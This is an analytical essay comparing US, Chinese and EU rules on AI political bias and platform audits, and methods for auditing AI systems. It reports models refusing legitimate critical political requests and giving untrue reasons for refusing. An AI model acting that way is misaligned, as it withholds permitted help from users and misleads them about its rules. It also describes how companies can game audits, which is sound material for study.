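Critics from different political traditions opposed the draft. The three digital-rights groups argue that accuracy has a clear meaning for a system that diagnoses disease from labelled examples, but not for a language model's behaviour as a whole. A model has little practical use after pretraining alone, and people have to choose what further training will reward, so developers have no unaltered version to go back to. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026) also told the FTC that any policy must be based on an accurate understanding of how AI models work.

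This is a good objection to a general duty of accuracy. It is weaker against a narrower rule that bans secretly instructing a model to give false answers to factual questions, because a court can judge a single false answer without comparing it with an unaltered model's answer.

The free-speech objection would apply to the narrower rule too. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation compare a developer's choices to a newspaper editor's. If an agency declared that readers expect the truth and required a newspaper with undisclosed ideological aims to change its editing or print a permanent disclaimer, nobody would call that consumer protection. The groups rely on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case in which the US Supreme Court held that social media platforms express themselves when they select and arrange posts. The Court wrote that it is "no job for government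 to decide" the right balance of private expression. That case was about other people's posts, so the groups are extending it by applying it to answers a company's own model writes.

Purnell and Thierer (2026), in *Comments of the R Street Institute*, reach a similar conclusion from a free-market position. To enforce the policy, they argue, officials would have to decide whether a company's stated ideology matches its code and its model's outputs. They point out that a video game can promote political values without disclosing them before purchase. The comparison is a little weak, since few people use video games to look up facts. They add that users can already learn about bias from published tests such as the Washington Post's, although those tests often rank the same companies differently.

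Both sets of critics expect later governments to use the same power for other purposes. The digital-rights groups imagine a future FTC declaring a model's treatment of climate science or vaccine safety a "suppression of accuracy". They also think the current draft is already partisan, because its examples of distortion include a developer that corrects for "historical injustices" and one that pursues "equity".

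The FTC has little evidence for its account of what consumers expect. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) objects that the agency names no false advertisement or deceived consumer. The digital-rights groups found no survey or complaint data in the draft, and they note that its footnotes show companies making different promises. Anthropic advertises Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure", which is not what xAI promises for Grok. The 90% figure suggests that people rely on AI answers, which makes a hidden slant more harmful, but it doesn't show what they think the answers are for.

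The groups still think a law could require companies to publish facts that already exist, such as training sources and system prompts, and they cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some openness about system prompts. They object to making a company declare that it has put ideology ahead of accuracy, because that would force it to describe its values in the government's terms. They would not yet require companies to publish scores on standard tests, because reviews keep finding that such tests do not measure what they are meant to.

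The FTC has more support on state laws. Purnell and Thierer share its worry about a patchwork of state rules. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, agrees that some state laws threaten free speech, but it urges the agency to restrain its own use of Section 5.

The Federal Trade Commission's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) was still listed as a proposal in the official record a month after comments closed on 31 July. A final version would announce which cases the agency intends to bring, but it would not have the force of law. A court would have to decide whether the conduct was deceptive.

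### China's tests for a public chatbot

China regulates chatbots that companies offer to the public, regardless of who buys them. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. Seven government bodies issued them, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The measures require AI output to uphold "core socialist values". It must not damage the country's image, undermine national unity or incite people to overthrow the socialist system. A company whose service could influence public opinion must also complete a security assessment and register its algorithm.

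A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, turns these duties into tests. It has been in force since 1 November 2025 and lists 31 risks, beginning with the political ones. The company starts with its training data. It samples each source before use and rejects the source if more than 5% of the sample is illegal or harmful. It also keeps a list of at least 10,000 keywords for filtering. The main checks have minimum sizes and pass marks:

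| What the company checks | Minimum size | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, reviewed by people | Random sample of 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | Bank of 2,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | Bank of 500 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | Bank of 500 questions | No more than 5% refused |

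The questions in the last row, which a model should answer, include ones about China's political system, history and national heroes, so a company can't pass the tests by making its chatbot avoid politics altogether. The chatbot has to answer most of these questions while avoiding the listed risks. The tests therefore push developers towards a model that describes the Chinese state in acceptable terms, which takes more work than training it to refuse.

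The company can run the tests itself or hire an assessor. It submits the results to the regulator, whose officials can ask the model their own questions. The standard is formally voluntary, but regulators use it to judge applications, so a company that ignored it would struggle to register.

### The same requests about ten governments

In March 2026, Meta's Oversight Board gave Chinese and American models identical political requests. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), which the Board published in July, covers ten models from six companies and requests about ten places. Five of the places enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five have no such laws or don't enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US).

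For each place, the researchers chose four targets, such as a named leader or the government in general. They made seven requests about each target and repeated every request five times, which produced 13,524 usable responses. Two requests were for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick), three were for a yes-or-no opinion, such as whether to support the target, and two involved violence. A classifier then labeled each response as a refusal or a fulfilled request, and its labels matched those of human reviewers on 97% of a separate sample.

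On average, the models refused 14% of requests for critical material about the permissive places and 34% about the restrictive ones. Some models accounted for most of the difference:

| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
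| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |

The reasons models gave were often untrue. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to write a flyer against Saudi Arabia's crown prince "or any other specific political leader", yet wrote flyers against Donald Trump and King Charles all five times. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the king. A user who believed these explanations would misunderstand the companies' rules.

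The two DeepSeek models, made in China, resemble Gemini and Llama in their refusals but differ in their opinions. DeepSeek-V3.2 answered all 60 opinion questions about China's leaders and institutions, and every answer favoured them. DeepSeek-R1 favoured them in 84% of its 56 answers, Grok 4 Fast in 2% of 60, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 3% of 31. R1 favoured Turkey's government in only 2% of its answers, so the DeepSeek models did not favour governments in general.

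China's tests would encourage this pattern, in which the model answers political questions in terms the state can accept. The researchers ran both models on Google's cloud service with its extra safety filters turned off, so the favourable answers probably came from the models themselves rather than from a filter that DeepSeek adds to its own app. The study can't show whether DeepSeek trained the models to pass the tests or they absorbed the view from Chinese text, some of which comes from state media. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that the academics who traced state media in training data found no evidence that governments had set out to influence chatbots.

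The refusals by American models are harder to interpret. The board suggests that they extend the effect of restrictive laws to other countries, so that a demonstrator in Brisbane might get less help with a flyer about China. To make this point, it sent its requests from an Australian internet address. But a model queried through a programming interface normally receives only the text of the request, and the flyer request began by saying that there was a protest in the country concerned. It could reasonably be read as coming from someone in Riyadh, where the flyer might lead to an arrest. When models advised against protesting in the restrictive places, 57% of their explanations did refer to risk, compared with 12% for the permissive ones. A request that placed the protest in Brisbane would have tested the board's claim directly.

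Taiwan also complicates the legal explanation because it strongly protects free speech but had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places. Claude Opus 4.1 refused 82.5% of requests for critical material about Taiwan, compared with an average of 47.5% for the other permissive places. Taiwan's dispute with China may make any request about it look sensitive.

The odds of refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive group of places, a statistically clear difference, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2.75 to 27. The researchers chose the ten places deliberately and wrote every request in English. They tested the models outside the finished chatbots, so users of those chatbots may see different results. The board says it can't determine the causes. It wants companies to disclose government requests that affect their models and to tell users when a legal restriction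 has shaped an answer.

Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, compares the study with the FTC's draft and calls the agency's premise speculative, while the board documented a "different yet real problem". The FTC's theory would do little about that problem because it applies to deliberate steering, not to caution that a model picked up from training data. The Energy Department's clause might cover it, because a chatbot that mocks one government and refuses to mock another arguably disfavours a viewpoint by default.

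### Who writes the rules and who can challenge them

| | US federal contracts | FTC proposal | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the criterion | The president and the budget office, with wording added by agencies | The FTC, on the president's orders | Government bodies and a national standards committee |
| Who applies it | The contractor tests and the agency judges | The FTC, case by case | The company tests and the regulator reviews |
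| What the public can read | The principles and the Energy Department's clause | The draft | The Measures and the standard |
| What a court can review | Withheld payments and terminations | Whether a company deceived consumers | Individual decisions, but not the Measures themselves |

China's standard sets much more precise numerical requirements than the American rules do, but it is no more precise about which content is forbidden. A company knows that its model must refuse 95% of forbidden questions, but it has to guess which remarks damage the country's image. It can't check its guesses against other companies' keyword lists and question banks, because those are private. American contractors have neither numerical requirements nor a settled list of forbidden subjects. Their bias test results go to the agency, and M-26-04 does not require the agency to publish them.

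The two countries differ most in how far companies can challenge the rules in court. A US company could argue that the FTC's policy violates the First Amendment, and a judge who agreed could stop the agency. That argument is weaker against the purchasing rules, since even the digital-rights groups accept that the government may generally choose what speech it buys. In China, a company can sue over a particular decision, such as a fine, but administrative litigation law does not let it ask a court to strike down the Measures. Chinese courts also answer to the Communist Party, whose rule the Measures protect.

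Courts can review the FTC's idea of accuracy only if somebody brings a case, and a developer that fears an investigation may quietly change its model instead. The digital-rights groups expect this because the draft doesn't specify how prominent a disclaimer has to be, so a cautious company would do more than the law could require. Section 5 gives consumers no right to sue, so a user who suspected that a chatbot had been steered could only complain to the FTC.

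## Audits under the European Union's Digital Services Act

In the European Union, users who think a platform has removed a post unfairly can complain to a regulator. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) also gives them a right of appeal, and it makes the largest platforms pay for a yearly audit of their own compliance. The strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as X, Facebook and TikTok, and are enforced by the European Commission, the EU's executive.

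### What a platform owes a user and the public

Suppose X's software removes a Lyon user's post that reads "Immigrants are ruining this town". Under Article 14, X must already have published the rule it applied and explained how it uses algorithms and human reviewers. It must also enforce the rule in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner". Article 17 requires X to tell the user which law or rule the post broke, whether software was involved, and how to challenge the decision.

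The user then has at least six months to complain to X free of charge under Article 20, and X can't let software alone decide the complaint. If X still refuses to restore the post, the user can take the dispute to a certified outside body under Article 21, although X doesn't have to accept its decision. Article 24 also requires X to send its reasons for the removal to a public database.

These articles govern how X applies its rules and leave it fairly free to choose them. If the post is legal, X may ban or allow it.

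Other duties cover the whole system. Article 15 requires a yearly public report on moderation, including the accuracy and possible error rate of automated tools. Article 27 requires a platform to explain the main factors its recommender system uses to rank posts, and Article 38 requires it to offer a version that doesn't profile users. Under Article 34, the platform must assess the risks its service creates, including those to elections and public debate, and under Article 35 it must reduce them. Article 40 lets regulators demand an explanation of how the platform's algorithms work and gives researchers access to its data. Article 37 requires the yearly audits.

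### BDO's audit of X

BDO's *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) covers 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025. X chose and paid BDO, an accounting firm. This is how the system is supposed to work, since Article 37 requires the platform to pay for the audit, and the European Commission's audit rules define the auditor as an organisation that the platform has contracted. X and BDO agreed the terms in March 2025, seven months into the audit period.

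BDO's overall opinion was "negative" because it gave no opinion on ten of the 75 requirements on which it reported. The Commission was investigating those ten, and BDO did not have enough information about the Commission's criteria. Without those ten, the overall opinion would have been "positive with comments". X passed 51 of the others, some with comments. For the remaining 14, nothing had happened that BDO could test, so it looked only at X's procedures. BDO found no outright failure in anything it tested, but it did not test X's risk assessments or researchers' access to public data.

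| Duty | What BDO did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Enforce rules objectively (Article 14) | Asked staff and read X's published rules | Passed |
| Report on moderation, including error rates (Article 15) | Made eleven checks, none of which mentions error rates | Passed |
| Give reasons for removals (Article 17) | Read templates and a notice sent to a user | Passed |
| Have qualified staff supervise appeals (Article 20) | Inspected decisions in the complaints system | Passed |
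| Suspend users who often post plainly illegal content (Article 23) | Read the policy and found no suspensions to inspect | Passed with comments |
| Explain the recommender system (Article 27) | Read X's terms and public documentation | Passed |
| Assess and reduce risks to elections and debate (Articles 34 and 35) | Did not test | No opinion |
| Give researchers public data (Article 40) | Did not test | No opinion |

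The test of objectivity was circular because the audit defined "diligent, objective, and proportionate" enforcement as enforcement that follows X's own policies, and X was responsible for interpreting the law and setting benchmarks. A one-sided rule would pass that test if X applied it faithfully. BDO's listed checks for this duty don't include reviewing any removed posts, so they couldn't show whether X applied its rules faithfully.

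BDO also gave X credit for having a suspension procedure under Article 23, though it found that in ten months X had not used it to suspend anyone for repeatedly posting plainly illegal content. X may deal with such people under its own rules instead, but an auditor interested in results would have asked why a platform of that size had not used the procedure. On the duty to publish moderation rules, BDO wrote that X had "partially complied" but still marked the result as positive.

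BDO examined some real notices and appeals, but the published audit report blacks out many descriptions of what it inspected, so readers can't tell how many cases BDO checked or how it chose them. None of the listed moderation checks covers the labels used to train a classifier, the threshold for removal or the wording of a prompt. X could use a classifier that wrongly removes twice as many posts from one group as from another and still get the same audit result.

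BDO also recorded no changes to the audited systems during the period, but the unapproved "white genocide" edit to Grok's prompt on X dates from May 2025. These facts are compatible only if Grok was not one of the audited systems.

### Whether the audits only check paperwork

The year before, X had a tougher auditor, which X's *Audit Implementation Report* (2024) names as FTI Consulting, a business consultancy. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) reports that FTI audited X's risk assessments even though the Commission was already investigating them, and wrote that it had "not seen evidence" that X had carried them out in a robust and effective way. FTI gave negative opinions on Articles 34 and 35, and X replaced it with BDO for the next audit.

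The order of events doesn't prove that X dropped FTI for being critical. But DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) considers the choice noteworthy, partly because FTI had broken with a norm that the larger firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG were trying to establish. Article 37 is meant to protect auditors' independence, for instance by banning fees that depend on the result, but it doesn't stop a platform from hiring a different auditor the next year.

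BDO's approach was not unusual. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared how audits of eight platforms assessed the duty to let users declare paid promotion. All eight passed, though the auditors interpreted the duty differently and tested it with varying rigour. In its audit of X, BDO accepted hashtags such as "#ad", which users can type even on a platform that has no feature for declaring paid promotion.

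KPMG (2026) counted positive conclusions on 79% of duties in the second year of audits, up from 72%, while negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. Platforms may have become more compliant, or auditors more lenient, and the percentages don't show which. KPMG audits platforms itself, so it has an interest in attributing the change to better compliance.

Google (2025) objects that a single negative conclusion makes the overall audit opinion negative, even if the only problem is how the company documented its compliance. If Google is right, readers can learn as little about users' experience from a failed audit as critics think they can from a passed one.

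The Commission's best answer to criticism of the audits is that it also investigates platforms itself. In November 2026 it reached preliminary findings against TikTok over a feed that kept recommending videos about sadness or body image to people who had watched similar ones. TikTok had identified some of these risks in its own assessments, but investigators found that it had not analysed them properly (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*). Checking only whether a risk assessment existed would not have revealed this.

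The Commission's case against Meta is less reassuring about the yearly cycle. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026), published on 3 December, concerns scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The risk from these advertisements remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual risk reports. Both sets of findings are preliminary, and a final decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

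### The Commission's cases against X

The Commission opened its first case against X in December 2023. Two years later it fined the company €120 million, the first penalty under the Act. EU Reporter's *Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* lists three breaches. X sold "verified" checkmarks without meaningfully verifying who was behind the accounts (Article 25), ran an advertising archive that was not transparent enough (Article 39), and failed to give researchers access to public data (Article 40).

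The last breach matters most to anyone who wants to check X's moderation. X publishes the data behind Community Notes, but researchers who wanted other public data faced a procedure full of obstacles, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. These obstacles made it harder to study several of the risks X is supposed to assess.

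X then promised to screen applications faster, provide the data for free and let eligible researchers collect public posts automatically. In July 2026 the Commission accepted the plan and gave X six months to carry it out (European Commission, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, had judged the plan insufficient because of weaknesses in the proposed audit. The Commission says it clarified several points in response. X must still submit an external audit of the changes, so part of the remedy depends on a kind of check that looks weak in light of BDO's report.

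X has challenged the decision at the EU's General Court. Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that the US Justice Department applied in September 2026 to support X's case.

In January 2026, the European Commission opened a separate investigation into Grok after users had generated sexualised images of real people, including material that may amount to child sexual abuse (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission is examining whether X assessed the risks before adding Grok's functions to the platform, as Article 34 requires for changes with a critical impact.

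Vergnolle (2026) notes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok. The investigation was still open when the article appeared on 3 December. Vergnolle argues that a platform shouldn't be able to leave an integrated service out of its risk reports. The point applies equally to Grok's politics, since a prompt edit can change what Grok tells people in public threads during an election campaign.

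The Commission also extended the 2023 case to cover X's recommender system, including a switch to one based on Grok, PPC Land reports. This part of the case bears most directly on political neutrality, because the recommender helps decide whose posts people see. But EU officials described the TikTok findings of November 2026 as their first direct challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommender, so they had evidently made no such finding against X by then. Isola (2026) expects the TikTok case to have implications for other large platforms with similar feeds, in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* Moving from repeated videos about sadness to repeated videos about one political party would still be a big step, since regulators would have to say what a balanced feed looks like.

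### The charge of censorship

Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee published a document about the fine against X and called it a "secret censorship ruling". Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* notes that the Act requires such decisions to be published. A Commission spokesperson defended the fine as objective and transparent enforcement, and said the EU has a "sovereign right" to make laws that protect its citizens.

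The fine itself is poor evidence of censorship because none of the three breaches involves leaving up a post that the Commission wanted removed. Two of them concern information that X failed to provide.

Critics have a better argument against Articles 34 and 35. "Harm to public debate" is a vague risk, and a company that could be fined 6% of its turnover may remove lawful posts to be safe. American digital-rights groups make a similar argument about the FTC's draft policy on AI accuracy. The Act's defenders can point out that companies must give reasons for removals and allow appeals, but these rules help people only after their posts have been removed.

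Evidence on how many lawful posts platforms remove because of the Act is thin. The public database records removals and the reasons for them, but not the posts themselves, so outsiders can't judge whether a removal was justified. BDO's report doesn't help either, because BDO didn't test compliance with Articles 34 and 35 or measure wrongful removals. Meta was already subject to the Act when it loosened its rules on hateful conduct in January 2025, which is some evidence against a strong effect. For a fair test, researchers could ask independent lawyers which posts in a random sample of removals were legal, and compare the results from before and after a platform changed its rules to reduce a risk.

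### Chatbots and the AI Act's election category

The EU wrote the Digital Services Act before ChatGPT existed, and the Act has no category for chatbots. Grok is covered at least where it forms part of X. *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (Bellissens, 2026) treats both X and Grok as subject to the Act. A standalone chatbot is harder to classify. The Act defines an online platform as a service that stores what users provide and spreads it to the public, which doesn't describe a private conversation. A chatbot that searches the web might count as a search engine instead. The same answer about a candidate could therefore fall under the Act when Grok posts it on X, but not when another company's chatbot gives it in private.

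The EU's AI Act applies to AI systems wherever people use them. Its list of high-risk uses includes systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote. The list leaves out tools whose output voters never see directly, such as software that plans a campaign's logistics. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, examine their data for bias, keep technical records and allow for human oversight. Providers of the election systems on the list check their own compliance, without an outside assessor.

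These duties were due to apply in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk rules for uses on this list to 2 December 2027.

A consultation tool such as Consult would probably fall outside the election category if an EU government used it, because it sorts replies for officials and involves no election or referendum. The Habermas Machine is a closer case. If a European city used it to help residents find common ground before a referendum on closing the main street, they would read its statements directly and then vote. But the category depends on what the provider intends the system to do, and the Habermas Machine's developers intend it to find agreement, even though some opinions shifted in their citizens' assembly.

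A chatbot that a campaign built to win votes would be high-risk even if it persuaded nobody, but an AI mediator that accidentally shifted a referendum might not be, unless its provider had advertised it as a way to change how people vote.

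## Assigning and checking responsibility for each choice

European law requires large platforms to give reasons when they remove a post. But a city may never have to explain why it told its model to report "constructive suggestions", and the developer may never have to tell the city about changes to the model.

### What accountability requires

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an auditor, a professional body or a journalist. The consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity.

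This definition excludes publishing information and asking the public for advice, though people often call both accountability. Publishing information doesn't oblige anyone to answer questions about it. When xAI put Grok's prompts online, outsiders could read them but could not make the company explain why some lines were missing. Accountability also concerns what an actor has already done, so OpenAI's survey asking the public for advice on its Model Spec was a consultation.

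Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) apply the definition to machine learning in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, asking who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. The accountable person need not have caused the harm. A senior official might have to answer for software that somebody else wrote, because the official can obtain an explanation and order a change.

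### The problem of many hands

In 1980 Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is responsible. Bovens adds that committee members often leave before anyone applies the rules they made, so an organisation's conduct can come from "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". In *Accountability in a computerized society* (1996), Nissenbaum extended the problem to software and named three more barriers to accountability: people treat faults as unavoidable bugs, they blame the computer, and companies own software without accepting liability for it. Cooper and colleagues recall that Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting.

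AI systems divide the work further. Suppose the city in the street example hires a contractor to run its forum, making the contractor the operator and the city its client. The final report leaves out disabled drivers' request for access to the closed street. Four parties then give explanations that may all be true. The data supplier says its labels followed the instructions. The developer says it built a general model and never saw the forum. The contractor says it used a leading model with ordinary settings, and the city says it relied on the contractor.

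*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) notes that actors in an AI supply chain may take responsibility only for the parts they control and ignore harm elsewhere. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls the result a "nobody's fault" environment. *No One to Blame* (2026) adds that the chain gets longer when developers train models on other models' output, such as old ChatGPT conversations.

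Knowledge of the risks is also split among companies. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that a supplier may keep a risk confidential or not know about it, and that some risks appear only when several companies' components work together. It proposes dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm.

Bovens lists four ways for a forum to assign responsibility when many people contributed to an outcome. It can hold the whole organisation responsible, or the person at the top, or any member, or each person for their own part. Judging each person separately is the fairest, but outsiders can rarely find out who did what. They don't need to if they hold the whole organisation responsible.

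Organisational and individual responsibility can work together. Outsiders deal with the organisation, which bears the consequences, while a named person inside it signs for each choice. In the street example, the city would answer to residents for the whole consultation and use its contract to get answers from the contractor, who would do the same with the developer. Parliamentary government already works this way, with civil servants answering to a minister who answers to parliament.

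### A signature and a record for each choice

One workable division for the street forum looks like this:

| Choice point | Who decides | Who signs | Record to keep | Test of its effect | Who may demand the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task and question | City | Head of the department that ordered the consultation | The commission, draft questions, and seed statements with their authors | Put different wordings to random halves of the residents | Residents, councillors |
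| Training text | Developer | Head of training data | Sources, filter rules, samples of removed text | Train small models with and without a filter | Regulator, approved auditor |
| Labels | Data supplier, developer | Developer's head of labelling | Instructions, make-up of the panel, every disagreement | Relabel a sample with a second panel | Contractor, auditor |
| Fine-tuning target | Developer | Head of model behaviour | Rater instructions, example answers, saved versions of the model | Ask each saved version the same questions | Regulator, approved auditor |
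| System prompt | Developer, contractor, city | Each party for its own layer | The full text the model received, with dates | Configuration test, paired inputs | City, auditor, residents after the forum closes |
| Aggregation rule | City | Official in charge of the consultation | The formula, the date of the choice, the alternatives | Recount the same votes under other rules | Residents, councillors |
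| Threshold | City, on the contractor's advice | Official in charge of the consultation | The cut-off, and errors above and below it | Move the cut-off and list what changes | Residents, auditor |
| Tests before release | Developer for the model, contractor for the forum | Whoever approved the release | Questions, pass marks, failures | Secret questions from an outsider | City, auditor |
| Later edits | Developer, hosting company or contractor | Head of the team that made the edit | Version, date, reason, results before and after | Rerun saved inputs | City, auditor |
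| Appeals | City | Head of complaints | Each complaint, its outcome and who reviewed it | Have another person decide a sample again | The resident concerned, an ombudsman |

The row on later edits matters because the city's results can change even when neither the city nor the contractor does anything. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports 37 suspected changes across 189 model services from ten providers, monitored for more than four months. OpenAI's 19 services showed no changes. The researchers had asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, but two declined to give details and two, including xAI, did not reply.

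Almost all the changes affected open models, which anyone can download and run. A city might choose such a model because it expects the model to stay the same, but a hosting company can still alter how it runs. By the test of contribution, knowledge, control and prevention, the company that made the change should sign for it and warn its customers. The contractor could have caught the change before the report went out, so it should sign a separate statement that it has rerun its own tests.

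Someone needs to sign off on the rule for combining people's preferences, even if the city never thinks about which rule to use. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) gave three models the preferences of groups and asked for a choice without stating a rule. In one experiment, GPT's choices matched one of the two rules being compared 95.5% of the time, Claude's 43.9% and Qwen's 59.2%. When the rule was stated, all three models applied it correctly in all 1,500 trials. A city that leaves the rule out of the instructions therefore leaves the choice to the supplier's model, but can easily take it back by stating the rule.

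Each party can honestly sign for the part of the system prompt it wrote without knowing the full prompt. *Position is Power* explains that organisations can add instructions without seeing each other's, so perhaps nobody is well placed to see them all. The record should therefore contain the complete text, which the contractor may need the developer's help to assemble.

### How an auditor checks a choice

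An auditor first needs dated logs. For each run, the contractor logs the model version, full prompt, settings, input and output. It then gives an outsider a hash of the log, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents. The outsider can't read the log from the hash, but can later use it to check whether the contractor has changed the log.

Logs can miss a change that the supplier never announced. Chauvin and colleagues found a cheap way to detect one. Every hour they sent each model the single letter "x" and asked for one token, a word or piece of a word, in reply. They also recorded the probabilities the model had given to the likeliest tokens. If ā₁ and ā₂ are a token's average log-probabilities in two periods and n is the number of tokens, the size of the change is

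S = (|ā₁ − ā₂| summed over all n tokens) / n

The figure varies a little even when nothing has been changed, because companies run many requests together on different machines. The researchers therefore flagged a change only when S was above 1 and far outside its usual range for that service. The method can detect a change but can't identify what changed. It also needs probabilities that only 23% of the services the researchers could reach on one large marketplace returned.

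The auditor can then use the logs to run a configuration test. The auditor should fix the list of alternatives before seeing any results, test every combination and publish all the results. The list should include different prompt wordings, even those that seem to mean the same thing. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) tested 82 models on two logically equivalent versions of a voting problem. One option received 4.3% of the answers under one wording and 68.8% under the other.

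Each combination also needs several runs. In *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, repeating an identical prompt changed the outcome in 8% of cases for GPT, 10% for Qwen and 20.4% for Claude. An auditor who ran each combination only once could mistake this random variation for the effect of a setting.

Paired inputs isolate one feature of the text. To check the abuse filter, the auditor could take 200 comments, copy each one with "close the street" changed to "keep the street open", and count how often the filter treats the two versions differently. The position of information can matter as much as its content. *Position is Power* gave six commercial models the same facts about a person's group, either in the system prompt or in the user's message. The models described the groups with more bias when the facts were in the system prompt. A contractor who adds "most of our users are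 pensioners" to the system prompt might therefore change the output more than a resident who mentions being a pensioner.

To check the labels, the auditor draws a random sample that includes removed comments and gives it to a second panel with a different make-up and the original instructions. If the panel disagrees mainly about comments from one side, the choice of labellers probably mattered. Giving a third panel new instructions would show how much the wording contributed. The auditor could learn little about the model from agreement between the panels, though, because Baumann and colleagues found no correlation between how well human labellers agreed on a task and how often a model's labels led to a wrong conclusion.

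Auditors can keep their questions secret to stop a company from behaving differently when it knows it is being audited. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements. Meta repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the scam advertisements it found, so the regulators saw fewer of them than users did.

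A company can cheat its way through an audit by changing very few answers. Suppose an auditor sends a classifier 400 comments, 200 from each side, and the company needs to shrink the gap in removal rates by one percentage point to pass. It needs to change only two answers. If the auditor already knows the true answers to 20 of the comments, and the company can't tell which, the chance of catching it is 1 − (1 − 2/400)²⁰, or about 10%.

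Godinot and colleagues propose making the company answer a much larger set of questions and commit to its answers. The auditor then uses encryption to retrieve some of the answers without revealing which ones. The company has to falsify far more answers to be confident of passing, so the auditor is more likely to notice the falsification.

Finally, the auditor has to show that the version under test is the one residents use. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) explains that testing a model's behaviour cannot verify this or confirm that its fine-tuning followed the contract. Statistical checks can still expose some substitutions. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for replies that would be unusual for the model a company claims to be running. When a company used another model for a tenth of its answers, the method detected the swap with 200 requests at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 setups. It wrongly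 flagged honest services no more than 6.9% of the time. These tests used open models, which an auditor can run for comparison.

Secure hardware gives stronger evidence. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes a processor that isolates the computation and signs a measurement of the software it has loaded. Each grant application gets a signed record that links the original document, the model, the scoring rules and the result. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes giving users evidence, along with their answers, that the model they are using has passed a particular audit.

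A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation is correct without revealing its contents, could establish which model ran, with no need for special hardware. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) uses the example of a bank proving that its credit scores come from an approved model. Bicakci thinks such proofs still require too much computation for large language models. All these techniques establish which model ran, but not whether it is fair.

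### An invented audit of the street consultation

Suppose the city's report ranks free parking at the edge of the closed zone first, ahead of a bus every ten minutes. A residents' group suspects that the prompt, "Report constructive suggestions", caused this ranking. The council appoints an auditor, who picks three prompts, two models and two aggregation rules, which makes 12 configurations. The auditor runs each configuration ten times on the same comments and votes, and records the idea it most often ranks first.

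Parking still has 80% approval overall and the buses 70%, but the two tie at 50% if the rule scores each idea by its approval in the area that likes it less. The model merges similar proposals before the software counts the votes, so the prompt and the model can change an idea's measured support by a percentage point or two.

| Prompt | Model A, overall approval | Model B, overall approval | Model A, approval in the less keen area | Model B, approval in the less keen area |
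|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Report constructive suggestions" | Parking (published) | Parking | Buses | Buses |
| "Report what residents said" | Parking | Parking | Parking | Buses |
| "List proposals and objections separately" | Parking | Parking | Buses | Buses |

The leading recommendation changes in five of the twelve. The auditor may conclude that the recommendation depends on the aggregation rule, since changing only that rule in the published configuration puts the buses first. Under overall approval, none of the prompts or models changed the winner, which doesn't support the group's suspicion about the prompt. Under the other rule, the ideas are nearly tied, so small differences in merging decide their order.

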